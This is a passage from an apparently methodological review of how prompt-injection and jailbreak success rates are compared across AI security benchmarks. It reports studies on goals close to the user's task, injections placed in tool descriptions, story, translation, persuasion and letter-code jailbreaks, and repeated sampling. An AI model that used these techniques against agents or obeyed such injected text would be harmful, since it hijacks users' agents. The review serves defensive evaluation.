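If only the success rates change, an attack that succeeds in 60% of shared cases may succeed in 10% of the others, so its rate on the overlap is a poor estimate of its rate elsewhere. The ranking could still carry over, with the stronger attack on the overlap remaining stronger in every other cell. If the ranking changes too, results on the shared cells don't show which attack is stronger elsewhere. Even if the ranking holds, the size of the lead may change, which would invalidate an anchored comparison because it assumes that an attack's advantage over the baseline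 stays the same.

### Goals close to the user's task

*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same user tasks with three kinds of attacker goal. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks for a recurring payment of the amount they usually pay for Spotify. The first kind of goal is the benchmark's own, which here is to change the user's password. The second is a wrong result close to the task, such as scheduling the payment for the following day. The third is a harmful result close to the task, such as raising the payment from 50 to 51.

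With a single attempt per case on AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 0.8% of attacks with the benchmark's own goals, 13.7% of those aimed at a wrong result and 2.1% of those aimed at a harmful result. The other six models followed 0% to 2.2% of attacks with the benchmark's own goals and 3.4% to 16.4% of those aimed at a wrong result. The table instead gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

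| Model | AgentDojo: own goals | AgentDojo: wrong result | AgentDojo: harmful result | AgentDyn: own goals | AgentDyn: wrong result | AgentDyn: harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
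| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |

Some of the increase may come from the experiment's design. When the new goal was a tool call, the attack counted as a success as soon as the agent called the right tool with the right key details. For the benchmarks' own goals, the final state of the simulated software had to show that the goal had been met. Gong and colleagues also discarded any new goal that another model could not carry out when told to, and they report no such screening for the benchmarks' own goals.

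Their tests on document tasks, such as answering questions and summarizing, avoid most of this problem because one language model judged the success of all three kinds of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate on these tasks was 0.4% for unrelated goals, 33.0% for wrong results and 13.9% for harmful ones. The choice of goal therefore makes a large difference even without the change in success checks.

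The effect on the order of the models is less clear. Gong and colleagues report that wrong and harmful goals produce different rankings, but on the document tasks only 2 of the 21 pairs of models switch order, and one of those switches depends on a difference of 0.2 percentage points. On AgentDojo 5 pairs switch, and on AgentDyn 9 do. The AgentDyn percentages are consistent with only about 100 cases per model, so chance could explain several of those reversals. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash have the two lowest rates for both kinds of goal in all three settings.

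Rates on the benchmarks' own goals are of little use for ranking these models. Three models score 0% on AgentDyn's goals, but their rates on wrong results are 16.5%, 35.3% and 41.0%. If the benchmarks shared only goals that every model resists, results on the overlap would therefore hide large differences between models, and a rate near zero there would be weak evidence that a model is safe in the unshared cells.

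This experiment doesn't show that attackers should switch to nearby goals. An attacker who wants the user's password, for example, gains nothing from a payment that goes out a day late. Gong and colleagues also note that they have not shown any improvement for an attacker whose objective is fixed.

### Rates that change while the order holds

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, changed the application, the goal and the wording of the attack together. They describe their test as covering 37 real-world applications. Thirty are system prompts, the standing instructions that developers wrote for custom chatbots on OpenAI's platform. The other seven are standard research tasks, such as spam detection. They ran the prompts on ordinary models without tools and did not attack any live application.

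The experiment paired each of 37 applications with 185 injected tasks and 21 attack wordings, which gives 37 × 185 × 21 = 143,745 queries. Usage policies allow 86 of the injected tasks and forbid the other 99. Five of the wordings are simple. The other 16 are complex, and most of those 16 are borrowed from jailbreaks.

| Application | Injected task | Attack wording | Llama 3 8B | Mixtral 8x22B | GPT-4o-mini |
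|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real prompt | allowed | simple | 71.5% | 73.6% | 41.9% |
| Real prompt | allowed | complex | 46.4% | 53.3% | 28.4% |
| Real prompt | forbidden | simple | 20.1% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| Real prompt | forbidden | complex | 12.6% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| Research task | allowed | simple | 33.7% | 58.8% | 18.0% |
| Research task | allowed | complex | 14.8% | 31.5% | 7.8% |
| Research task | forbidden | simple | 10.5% | 14.0% | 4.3% |
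| Research task | forbidden | complex | 3.8% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

The rates range from 2.8% to 73.6%, but the rankings hardly change. GPT-4o-mini has the lowest rate in all eight rows, and Mixtral has the highest in seven. Simple wordings succeed more often than complex ones in all 12 comparisons. A reader who saw only the research tasks would have badly underestimated the danger to real chatbots but still picked the right model and type of wording.

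Averaged over the three models, the advantage of simple wordings ranges from 4.9 to 19.6 percentage points. The advantage varies less when measured in odds, as Cochran would have expected, with simple wordings multiplying the odds of success by 1.7 to 2.7. An anchored comparison in percentage points would therefore give wrong results here, even though the ranking is stable.

These are averages over groups of attacks, and individual wordings were less consistent. All five simple wordings were among the six most successful on Llama 3 and Mixtral, but one of them came 13th on GPT-4o-mini. These models are also old, but Cui and colleagues found the same pattern on the newer GPT-5-mini. Its rates were 28% for real prompts compared with 7% for research tasks; 43% for allowed tasks compared with 10% for forbidden ones; and 32% for simple wordings compared with 22% for complex ones.

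Cui and colleagues attribute the difference between real and research applications to how wide a range of requests each one accepts. A virtual girlfriend chatbot with no fixed topic followed about 63% of the attacks, while a spam detector that could answer only "spam" or "not spam" followed about 6%. A real prompt for converting technical commands into a fixed format was also hard to attack, which suggests that how narrow the task is matters more than whether a developer or a researcher wrote the prompt. The measure also makes open-ended chatbots look worse than they are. An attack counted as successful if the response addressed the injected task without refusing, but answering an extra harmless question is barely a failure for a general companion.

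*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, shows a similar pattern in newer models. Seven agents faced up to 64 attack attempts per task, where the attacker's goal was either to change only the agent's answer or to change something in the application. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate for both goals, at 41% for answers and 8% for actions, and GPT-5.5 had the second lowest, at 81% and 29%. Only 3 of the 21 pairs of agents rank in a different order on the two goals, all of them among agents that followed more than 96% of the answer attacks. But the gaps between agents change considerably; for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are 5 points apart on answers and 31 on actions.

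The closest agreement comes from systems that use language models to sort search results. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.969 between models' vulnerability on general searches and on specialized ones. The subject matter changed but the attacker's goal and the form of the task did not, so this is a much smaller change than going from posting a link to deleting an account.

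### Why an untested cell is hard to predict

If each application and each attacker goal added a fixed amount to the success rate, a reader could work out the rate for an untested combination from neighbouring ones. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) provides a test of this idea, with 3,000 attacks on models that produce industrial documents. The average success rate varied little between applications, from 59.0% to 70.4%, but the rates for individual combinations of application and goal varied far more.

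In predictive maintenance, attacks meant to make the model falsify information succeeded 97% of the time, the highest falsification rate in any application, but attacks meant to make it suppress information succeeded 27% of the time. In quality-control inspection, suppression attacks succeeded 78% of the time. Someone who knew the falsification rates for both applications and the suppression rate for quality control would have predicted a suppression rate of at least 78% in predictive maintenance, because falsification succeeded at least as often there as in quality control.

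The applications and goals therefore interact, so a reader can't reliably fill in an empty cell even when both papers have tested that application and that goal separately. A guess from neighbouring cells would have missed by about 50 points here, which supports keeping the bounds for untested cells at 0% to 100%, even if they may look too cautious.

### The same text in a different place

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) changed only the injection point, keeping the application, goal and attack text the same. They ran 13 models on AgentDojo's four suites. They placed the injected text either in a tool's output, as in most tests of indirect prompt injection, or in the tool's description, which the model reads to learn what the tool does before choosing one.

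The average success rate changed little, from 37.5% in tool outputs to 31.5% in descriptions, but 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%) reversed order. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of all pairs, which is within the 95% interval for the reversal rate (39.7% to 52.6%). The share of pairs that reversed ranged from 38.5% in the travel suite to 57.7% in Workspace.

| Model | Attack in tool output | Attack in tool description |
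|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |

GPT-5.4 appears perfectly safe and GPT-4.1 dangerous when the attack is injected into tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 appears safer of the two when it is injected into tool descriptions. The ranking reversed even though the average attack success rate stayed about the same. Between real and research applications, the rates changed but the ranking didn't. A change in the average, or the lack of one, is therefore not evidence of whether the ranking changed.

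Because of this result, comparing models or defences across benchmarks may mislead when the benchmarks share an application and attacker goal but inject in different places. For three models on the banking suite, repeating the user's request after each tool output cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 10.4% when the attack was in a tool output. When the attack was in a tool description, the rate went from 51.1% to 54.6%, so the defence did not help. A filter that withheld tools from the model stopped every attack in both places, but it cut the share of ordinary user tasks completed from 64.6% to 27.1%.

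Using the worse of the two injection places instead of tool outputs alone raised the success rate only slightly for most models. The average rise was 9.1 points, but the median was 1.4, and the average was 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. The models faced different numbers of cases (in banking, 45 for GPT-4.1 and 144 for Gemini-3-Flash), which weakens comparisons between them. Each model faced the same number of cases in both places, so a different mix of cases is unlikely to explain the change in its success rate.

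The riskier place of injection for a model was fairly predictable across applications. Sakib and colleagues used results from three suites to guess the riskier place in the fourth and were right in 76.9% of cases. Guessing from other companies' models did not work. Testing five cases in both places was about as useful as results from the other three suites, which suggests doing this small test before applying a result to a new application.

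This pattern did not hold for every model in a small repeat with four new scenarios. Llama-3.3-70B followed 75% of attacks in descriptions and 25% in outputs, although outputs had been riskier for it in all four AgentDojo suites. The riskier place stayed the same for Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4.1.

Sakib and colleagues used only one family of attack texts, so their experiment can't show whether the ranking of attacks changes with the place of injection. *DecisionRobust* (2026) tested four templates on six models that make decisions from text, and no template was best on every model. On four of the models, attacks worked better when placed after the observed information than after the question, and on the other two they worked worse.

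Sakib and colleagues also found that the differences between models varied more from one attacker goal to another than between the two places of injection. This may be partly because there were many goals and only two places. Even so, a ranking of models based on a few shared goals may not hold for other goals.

### Scenarios and models in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition organized by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. The success rate is a share of attempts, so it isn't comparable with rates measured as a share of test cases.

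Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that call tools, 3.13% against agents that operate a computer screen and 2.51% against coding agents. However, some models were more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% against 8.9%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (1.1% against 0.6%).

These differences may not come from the type of agent. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, while language models simulated some of the tool outputs in the other scenarios. Participants also chose which scenarios and models to attack. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 19 models, similarly warns that the task, its difficulty and the attacks that fit it vary together.

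The competition offers some evidence that attacks rank differently on different types of agent. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for each type of agent. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list, so a team that found the best strategy on a shared coding application would have little reason to expect it to be the best on a shopping site. The evidence is rough, because a typical attempt used about four strategies and a few prolific participants could dominate a category.

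Some attacks transferred widely across scenarios and models. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. The group contains only successful attacks, so it shows that the approach can work in many scenarios but not how often it works.

Dziemian and colleagues then re-ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. The attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B never succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. Two attacks with similar success rates on a weak model can therefore have very different success rates on a strong one.

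The mix of attacks also affected the ranking of the models. In the competition, attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. In the re-run, they succeeded against it 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen3 VL (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%). The re-run set contained 344 attacks that had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, so a different selection of attacks could have changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model both times, with attack success rates of 0.5% in the competition and 2.5% in the re-run.

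### Why some goals are harder than others

The simplest reason is that some goals take more steps than others. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each step of the attacker's task, and the steps are independent, it completes a one-step goal 90% of the time, a ten-step goal 35% of the time and a twenty-step goal 12% of the time. Real steps aren't independent. AgentDojo's goals span this range.

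The number of steps in an attack can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A accepts 80% of injections and completes each step with 85% probability, while model B accepts 50% and completes each step with 98% probability.

| | One-step goal | Ten-step goal |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68% | 16% |
| Model B | 49% | 41% |

Model A looks more vulnerable than Model B on short goals because it is easier to persuade, but less vulnerable on long goals because Model B is better at completing them. The ranking of two attacks can change with goal length in the same way if one is better at getting the agent to start the attacker's task and the other is better at keeping it on that task.

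Goals also differ in how obviously harmful they are. In the experiments by Cui and colleagues, Llama 3 carried out 48% of the allowed tasks and 13% of the forbidden ones. It never carried out about a third of the forbidden tasks, whatever the application or wording, but it carried out one of them 66% of the time. Inventing a celebrity scandal was among the forbidden tasks that succeeded most often across the models. Success probably depends on whether the model recognizes the harm, and a task's policy category is only a rough guide to that.

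The remaining reason is closeness to the user's task. An agent already scheduling a payment only has to change the date to meet one attacker's goal, but it would have to start an unrelated task to change a password. Gong and colleagues measured closeness by how likely a language model was to produce each target response. On this measure, the typical gap between the target response and the legitimate answer was 53% to 74% smaller for wrong results than for unrelated goals, and 45% to 61% smaller for harmful results.

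Attacks aimed at harmful results succeeded less often than attacks aimed at wrong ones for every model in all three settings. The natural explanation is that the harm was visible, but the harmful results were also somewhat further from the legitimate answer, which may account for part of the difference. The competition can't separate the effects of harm and distance either, because its designers kept every harmful action related to the agent's current task.

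In ordinary benchmarks, a goal's length, apparent harm and distance from the user's task tend to increase together. Deleting an account can take several steps, looks harmful and is unrelated to most user requests, while changing a detail in a reply is short, mild and close to the task. Anyone extending a result from shared cells to unshared ones should therefore record all three features for each goal. If the shared goals are all short and mild, a lead on them is weak evidence of a lead on account deletion, even in the same application.

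## Experiments that change the judge, the number of attempts or the target's settings

Two benchmarks can share every application, intent and injection point and still report very different success rates if the teams used different judges, allowed different numbers of attempts or ran the target with different settings. Several experiments keep the cases the same and change one of these factors. Many use chatbot jailbreaks, because a chatbot's answer is easy to sample or judge again.

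### Three judges for the same 50 requests

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three small open-weight models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They scored the responses in three ways. Keyword matching counted a response as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A classifier trained on human preferences gave each response a risk score. The third judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, was given written instructions to assess whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table shows average success rates across the three models for four of the attacks.

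| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Fictional story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Of the 28 pairs of attacks, 20 switch order between keyword matching and the model judge. Translating requests into low-resource languages, which have little text for a model to learn from (Zulu and Scots Gaelic, for example), was the best of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the worst under the model judge. This is partly because the models often misunderstood the task. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses that the researchers read, the model had translated the request back into English without answering it. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal.

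None of the judges is consistently stricter than the others, since the classifier counted no successes for the fictional stories and the model judge counted 56 out of 150. Nobody had checked the model judge against human labels for these responses, and two of the attacks used the same model to write or select their prompts. The scoring procedures also differed in which response they used when a request had several, so the judges alone don't explain the gaps. The ranking of the target models changed less across the three procedures than the ranking of the attacks, and Vicuna was the most vulnerable under all three.

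Agent benchmarks can have the same problem even when a program judges the attacks. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) audited a benchmark that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted it to use. But the user's task often needed that tool too, so an agent that ignored the injection and queried a database for the user could count as compromised. Shaw re-scored 258 saved runs by checking what the agent had done with the tool, and the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

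When the same judge scores both sides of a comparison, the result can depend less on the choice of judge than the success rates do. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026), four judges scored the same stored responses to test whether a decoy image makes a defence more effective. The success rates they gave for one attack differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they disagreed about code that would run but lacked the harmful part. All four still found that the decoy significantly lowered the rate. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the target, the rate fell from 79% to 32% according to one judge and from 68% to 21% according to another, a drop of 47 percentage points in both cases.

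The decoy comparison probably held up because the responses were similar in kind with and without the image, so a judge's errors affected both rates. Nguyen and colleagues compared translations with stories and persuasive messages, which mislead judges in different ways. Two injection attacks that aim for the same end state on GitLab are more like the decoy comparison.

### Calculating the effect of a judge's errors

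The earlier judge formula, measured ASR = tα + f(1 − α), shows how large these effects can be. Here α is the true success rate, and t and f are the shares of real successes and of failures that the judge accepts (its true and false positive rates). In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe targets score 46% and 60% because the judge has t = 76% and f = 16% on the first and t = 90% and f = 30% on the second. The judge is equally accurate on both targets, so reporting only its accuracy would hide this difference.

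The same error rates can reverse a ranking of attacks if the judge has the first pair on attack A's outputs and the second pair on attack B's. A true success rate of 30% for A would then be measured as 34%, and a true rate of 20% for B would be measured as 42%.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured the error rates of four automated judges by comparing them with human majority votes on 596 chatbot responses. The published figures imply that the human majority called about 270 of the responses (45%) harmful. They also imply the following values of t and f for each judge, and the success rate it would have reported.

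| Judge | t | f | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

A reader who saw only the last column might think it described four different attacks. The three lower judges are small general-purpose models whose instructions Gao did not tune, so larger models with better instructions may do much better.

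Gao suggests correcting the classifier's rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of its accepted cases that are real successes. This works well on the data that supplied the precision, where 53% × 0.835 is about 44%. But precision depends on how common real successes are. If the true rate were 10%, the classifier would report about 24%, and the correction would give 20%, twice the truth. Solving the judge formula for α avoids this:

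α = (measured ASR − f) / (t − f).

It still requires error rates for that specific attack and target, and it magnifies noise when t and f are close. For the Qwen2.5-3B judge, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes an error of about 19 points in α.

### More attempts, higher rates

If an attack has a fixed chance p of success on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success in K tries is

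1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The chance that a judge accepts at least one failed response grows in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge has a false positive rate of 1% and scores 50 responses per request, an attack that never works would have a measured success rate of 39.5%.

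The jailbreak study mentioned earlier that compared 392 tries with one reported success rates on Llama 2 13B of 89% for a method that varies how the model samples its words and 31% for an older method that searches for text to append to the request. The first method generated eight responses at each of 49 sampling settings and submitted the most promising one to the judge. The second used one response, from the last of its 500 search steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the older method as successful if any of 392 appended texts from its search succeeded.

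They then tested whether the sampling settings were responsible for the result by drawing 49 responses per request from each setting. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature, because a higher temperature spread the successes over more requests. The average success rate of a single response is not enough to calculate the rate for many responses. With an average of 20%, the rate after 49 responses is still 20% if a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, but nearly 100% if every request has a 20% chance each time.

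Repeating a request enough times may work without any attack technique. Chouldechova and colleagues got their 83% success rate by repeating unaltered requests, but they used a temperature of 2.0, which few products would use, and some of the requests were fairly harmless. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same idea on Llama 2 7B at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. According to the model judge, none of their 50 unaltered requests succeeded on a single try, but half succeeded at least once in 100 tries. For the same 100 tries, keyword matching gave a success rate of 100%, and a rough reading by one of the researchers gave 42%.

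The number of attempts can also change which attack succeeds more often. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first gave the fictional-story attack one response per request and the rewriting attack five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The story attack succeeded on 32% of requests and the rewriting attack on 64%. When they instead gave the story attack five responses and the rewriting attack one search of five rounds, the story attack rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The rewriting attack lost starting points as well as responses, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Nobody repeated the experiment to check for chance variation.

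In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini reversed when only the number of tries changed. An attack that makes random changes to a request's text did worse than a trained attack on the first try, but better by the fifteenth.

Feng and colleagues also propose a way to predict success at large budgets from smaller ones. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. For large budgets, this gives

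ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n/N)^a,

where a is one of the curve's two parameters. It is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. Two attacks that both reach 60% after 100 tries would reach about 84% and 68% after 1,000 tries if their values of a were 0.4 and 0.1. In their tests, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The formula assumes independent tries, so it doesn't apply to an attack that learns from each failure.

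Rates per attempt, like those Dziemian and colleagues report from their competition, can look low for the same reason. Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded in 0.5% of attempts on average. If every scenario had that same chance per attempt, 200 attempts at each would succeed at least once in 63% of scenarios. The real figure could be much lower, because some scenarios may have been nearly impossible.

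### Reporting every setting of an attack

Many attacks have settings of their own, and papers usually report the rate for one choice. Maple and colleagues propose adding two numbers. The first measures how far the best setting is from the average:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

Variant sensitivity is 0 if all settings work equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds. The PAIR results on Mistral-7B, described earlier, have a variant sensitivity of about 0.42 and a union coverage of 88%.

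Maple and colleagues found more extreme results for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model an invented letter code and then sends the request in that code. They tested 36 settings on each of three models.

| Target | Best setting | Mean | Any of the 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% |

By the paper's definitions, six of the settings tested on Mistral-7B leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they use no code. These six average 66%, compared with 6% for the 30 settings that do use a code. The 81% therefore mostly reflects how readily this model answers harmful requests sent without a code. A single rate would have hidden this, which is a good reason to publish the results for every setting.

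Maple and colleagues agree that an attack's best setting matters because attackers will use it, but argue that other settings matter too, since an attacker can try several and different settings succeed on different requests. They accept that nobody can run every setting of a complicated attack, and ask only for results from the settings a team has already tested.

Variant sensitivity and union coverage both still depend on which settings the team tries. Variant sensitivity is only 0.19 among the six bijection settings without a code, but 0.80 over all 36. Union coverage has the same fault as a best-of-392 rate, because each added setting is another attempt that can raise the result but never lower it. Comparing PAIR over nine settings with bijection learning over 36 is therefore unfair. Rerunning the best setting might also have produced some of the increase, but the experiments did not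 test this. A useful comparison would run one setting 36 times and each of 36 settings once.

### The model, the scaffold and the amount of reasoning

*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 scaffolds, including Codex and Claude Code, with five models each. The attack changes files, tools, memory and other parts of the agent's surroundings over several rounds, while the user's task stays the same. It succeeded in 85.0% of cases overall. Differences between models accounted for 73.6% of the variation in success rates among the 75 combinations, and differences between scaffolds for 25.2%. Particular pairings of a model with a scaffold accounted for the remaining variation, about 1%.

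The roughly three-to-one split between the model's share and the scaffold's depends on a few unusual systems. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 59.2% of the time, while the other four models ranged from 87.9% to 94.7%. Recalculating from the published table without Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 13% for the model and 84% for the scaffold. Leaving out Aider instead, the scaffold with by far the lowest attack success rate of the 15, reduces the scaffold's share from 25% to about 7%. The attack also had fewer points of entry in some scaffolds than in others, so not all of the scaffold's share reflects how carefully each one handles untrusted content.

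Two papers that test the same model can have very different targets if they run it in different applications. With GPT-5.5, the attack success rate in *OpenART Arena* ranged from 61.2% in Aider to 100% in OpenCode.

Changing a model's settings can change how often attacks succeed, even when the model and scaffold stay the same. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tests coding agents that control robot arms. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 72.2% of cases at low reasoning effort, 75.0% at medium and 94.3% at high. The sample was small, since the percentages fit 26 of 36 cases at low effort and 33 of 35 at high. For indirect prompt injection, the rates across all five combinations of model and effort ranged from 81.8% to 90.9%, which could be a difference of one case in 11. The overall increase therefore came mainly from the other kinds of test, such as openly harmful instructions.

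None of these agents refused a task at any setting. The paper attributes the higher rate at high effort to greater skill at operating the arm, so the lower rate at low effort does not indicate caution.

### Agents that fail the attacker's task too

The same problem affects web agents. The agents in WASP often started on the attacker's task but could not finish it, which Evtimov and colleagues call "security by incompetence". Agents built on newer models still show this pattern. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), WASP-style attacks diverted undefended agents in up to 52.8% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 5.6%. *When Bots Take the Bait* also attributes most failed attacks to the agents' limits. The agents ran out of time, got stuck on unresponsive parts of a page or clicked on the wrong elements.

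An agent like this may become less safe when its developer makes it more capable, even if it follows injections just as readily as before. Comparing full success rates for a weak agent and a strong one therefore partly measures how skilled they are.

One remedy is to count partial successes, where the injection diverts the agent from the user's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this with WASP and reports rates for undefended agents of 14.6% to 29.2% on GitLab and 36.1% to 61.1% on the forum. *ceLLMate* counts only completed goals and reports less than 17% for o1 and less than 7% for four other models. The two papers test different models and define success differently, so a table listing their numbers side by side would be misleading. Counting partial successes also gives an agent that takes one wrong step the same score as one that hands over a project.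 It is best to report both rates, because in WASP's own runs with o1, only about a fifth of the diversions ended with the attacker's goal complete.

The other remedy is to condition on capability by calculating the rate only for agents or cases where the agent is able to do the work. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) takes the cases where the agent completed the user's task and calculates the share in which the attack succeeded. This leaves out agents that accomplish nothing, but it also leaves out cases where the attack itself prevented the agent from completing the task. An attack that takes over the agent completely would therefore look weak. Suppose an attack succeeds in 40 of 100 cases, and in 30 of those the agent abandons the user's task. If the agent completes the user's task in 50 of the 100 cases, the conditional rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, which is half the overall rate.

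Measuring capability without the attack is safer. Shaw first gave four models ten trivial tool-use tasks. Three completed all ten, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, completed none because it never produced a valid tool call. Shaw reports that model's security as unmeasurable, since an attack success rate near zero would not be evidence that it resists attacks. A stricter test would have the user openly request the attacker's task, without any injection, and compare agents only on the goals they can all complete. This works for harmless-looking goals, but an agent may refuse an openly harmful request even if it has the skill to complete it.

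Low capability doesn't explain every low attack success rate. In *OpenART Arena*, Aider completed only 70.7% of ordinary tasks, the fewest of any scaffold, so its low attack success rate may be partly due to low capability. OpenClaw completed 90.8% but still had the second-lowest attack success rate, at 79.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more ordinary tasks than any other model and had the lowest attack success rate. The model and the rate of ordinary task completion together explain 91.3% of the variation in attack success, and adding the scaffold raises this to 98.9%.

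### What saved runs can repair

Some of these differences can be removed after the fact, if both teams kept their logs.

| Difference between two papers | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Judge | Score both sets of saved outputs with the same judge |
| Partial or full success | Re-score from the saved actions and final states |
| One paper allowed more attempts | Recalculate its rate for the smaller number |
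| Model, scaffold, temperature or reasoning effort | New runs |
| The injection never reached the agent | New runs |

Shaw's audit required both saved and new runs. The saved runs were enough to check what the agent did with each tool. But the benchmark had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections, and rescoring could not show how the agent would respond to text it never received. After Shaw repaired the delivery and scoring and reran the tests, the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 62.8% to 0%. The model opened the content containing the injection in 41 of 43 cases and completed the user's part of the task in 72%, so a lack of capability was not the main reason the attacks failed.

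For attempts, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact formula. If a log holds M responses to a request and k of them are successes, the chance that N responses drawn at random include at least one success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes among ten responses, five tries would succeed 78% of the time. Averaging over requests gives the success rate for N tries. The tries have to be genuinely different, because repeating one prompt to a model that always gives the same answer adds nothing. The formula also works only downward. A best-of-392 log can supply a single-try rate, but a log with one response per request cannot supply a best-of-392 rate.

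Early stopping limits how much re-judging saved responses can correct the results. Many attacks stop at the first response that their own judge accepts. If a stricter judge later rejects that response, the log has no further attempts to check, although the next one might have succeeded. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses one fast scorer to steer the attack and decide when to stop, then has five other models re-judge each apparent success and requires at least four to agree. This removes many false successes, but the panel never judges responses that the fast scorer rejected, so the confirmed rate may be too low. Continuing the attack for all its allowed attempts on a random sample of cases, whatever the first scorer decides, would show how many successes the early stops missed.

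## Studies that run many models on several benchmarks

If a study runs the same ten models on two benchmarks with the same scaffold and settings, the results show how scores on one benchmark relate to scores on the other, even if the benchmarks have no cases in common. The methods for this comparison come from educational testing, and several groups have recently applied them to language models.

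### The item response model

An attack success rate gives every case the same weight, so resisting a weak attack counts as much as resisting a strong one. Item response theory instead estimates a position for each model and each case on one scale. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model resists the attack in a case is

P(resists) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

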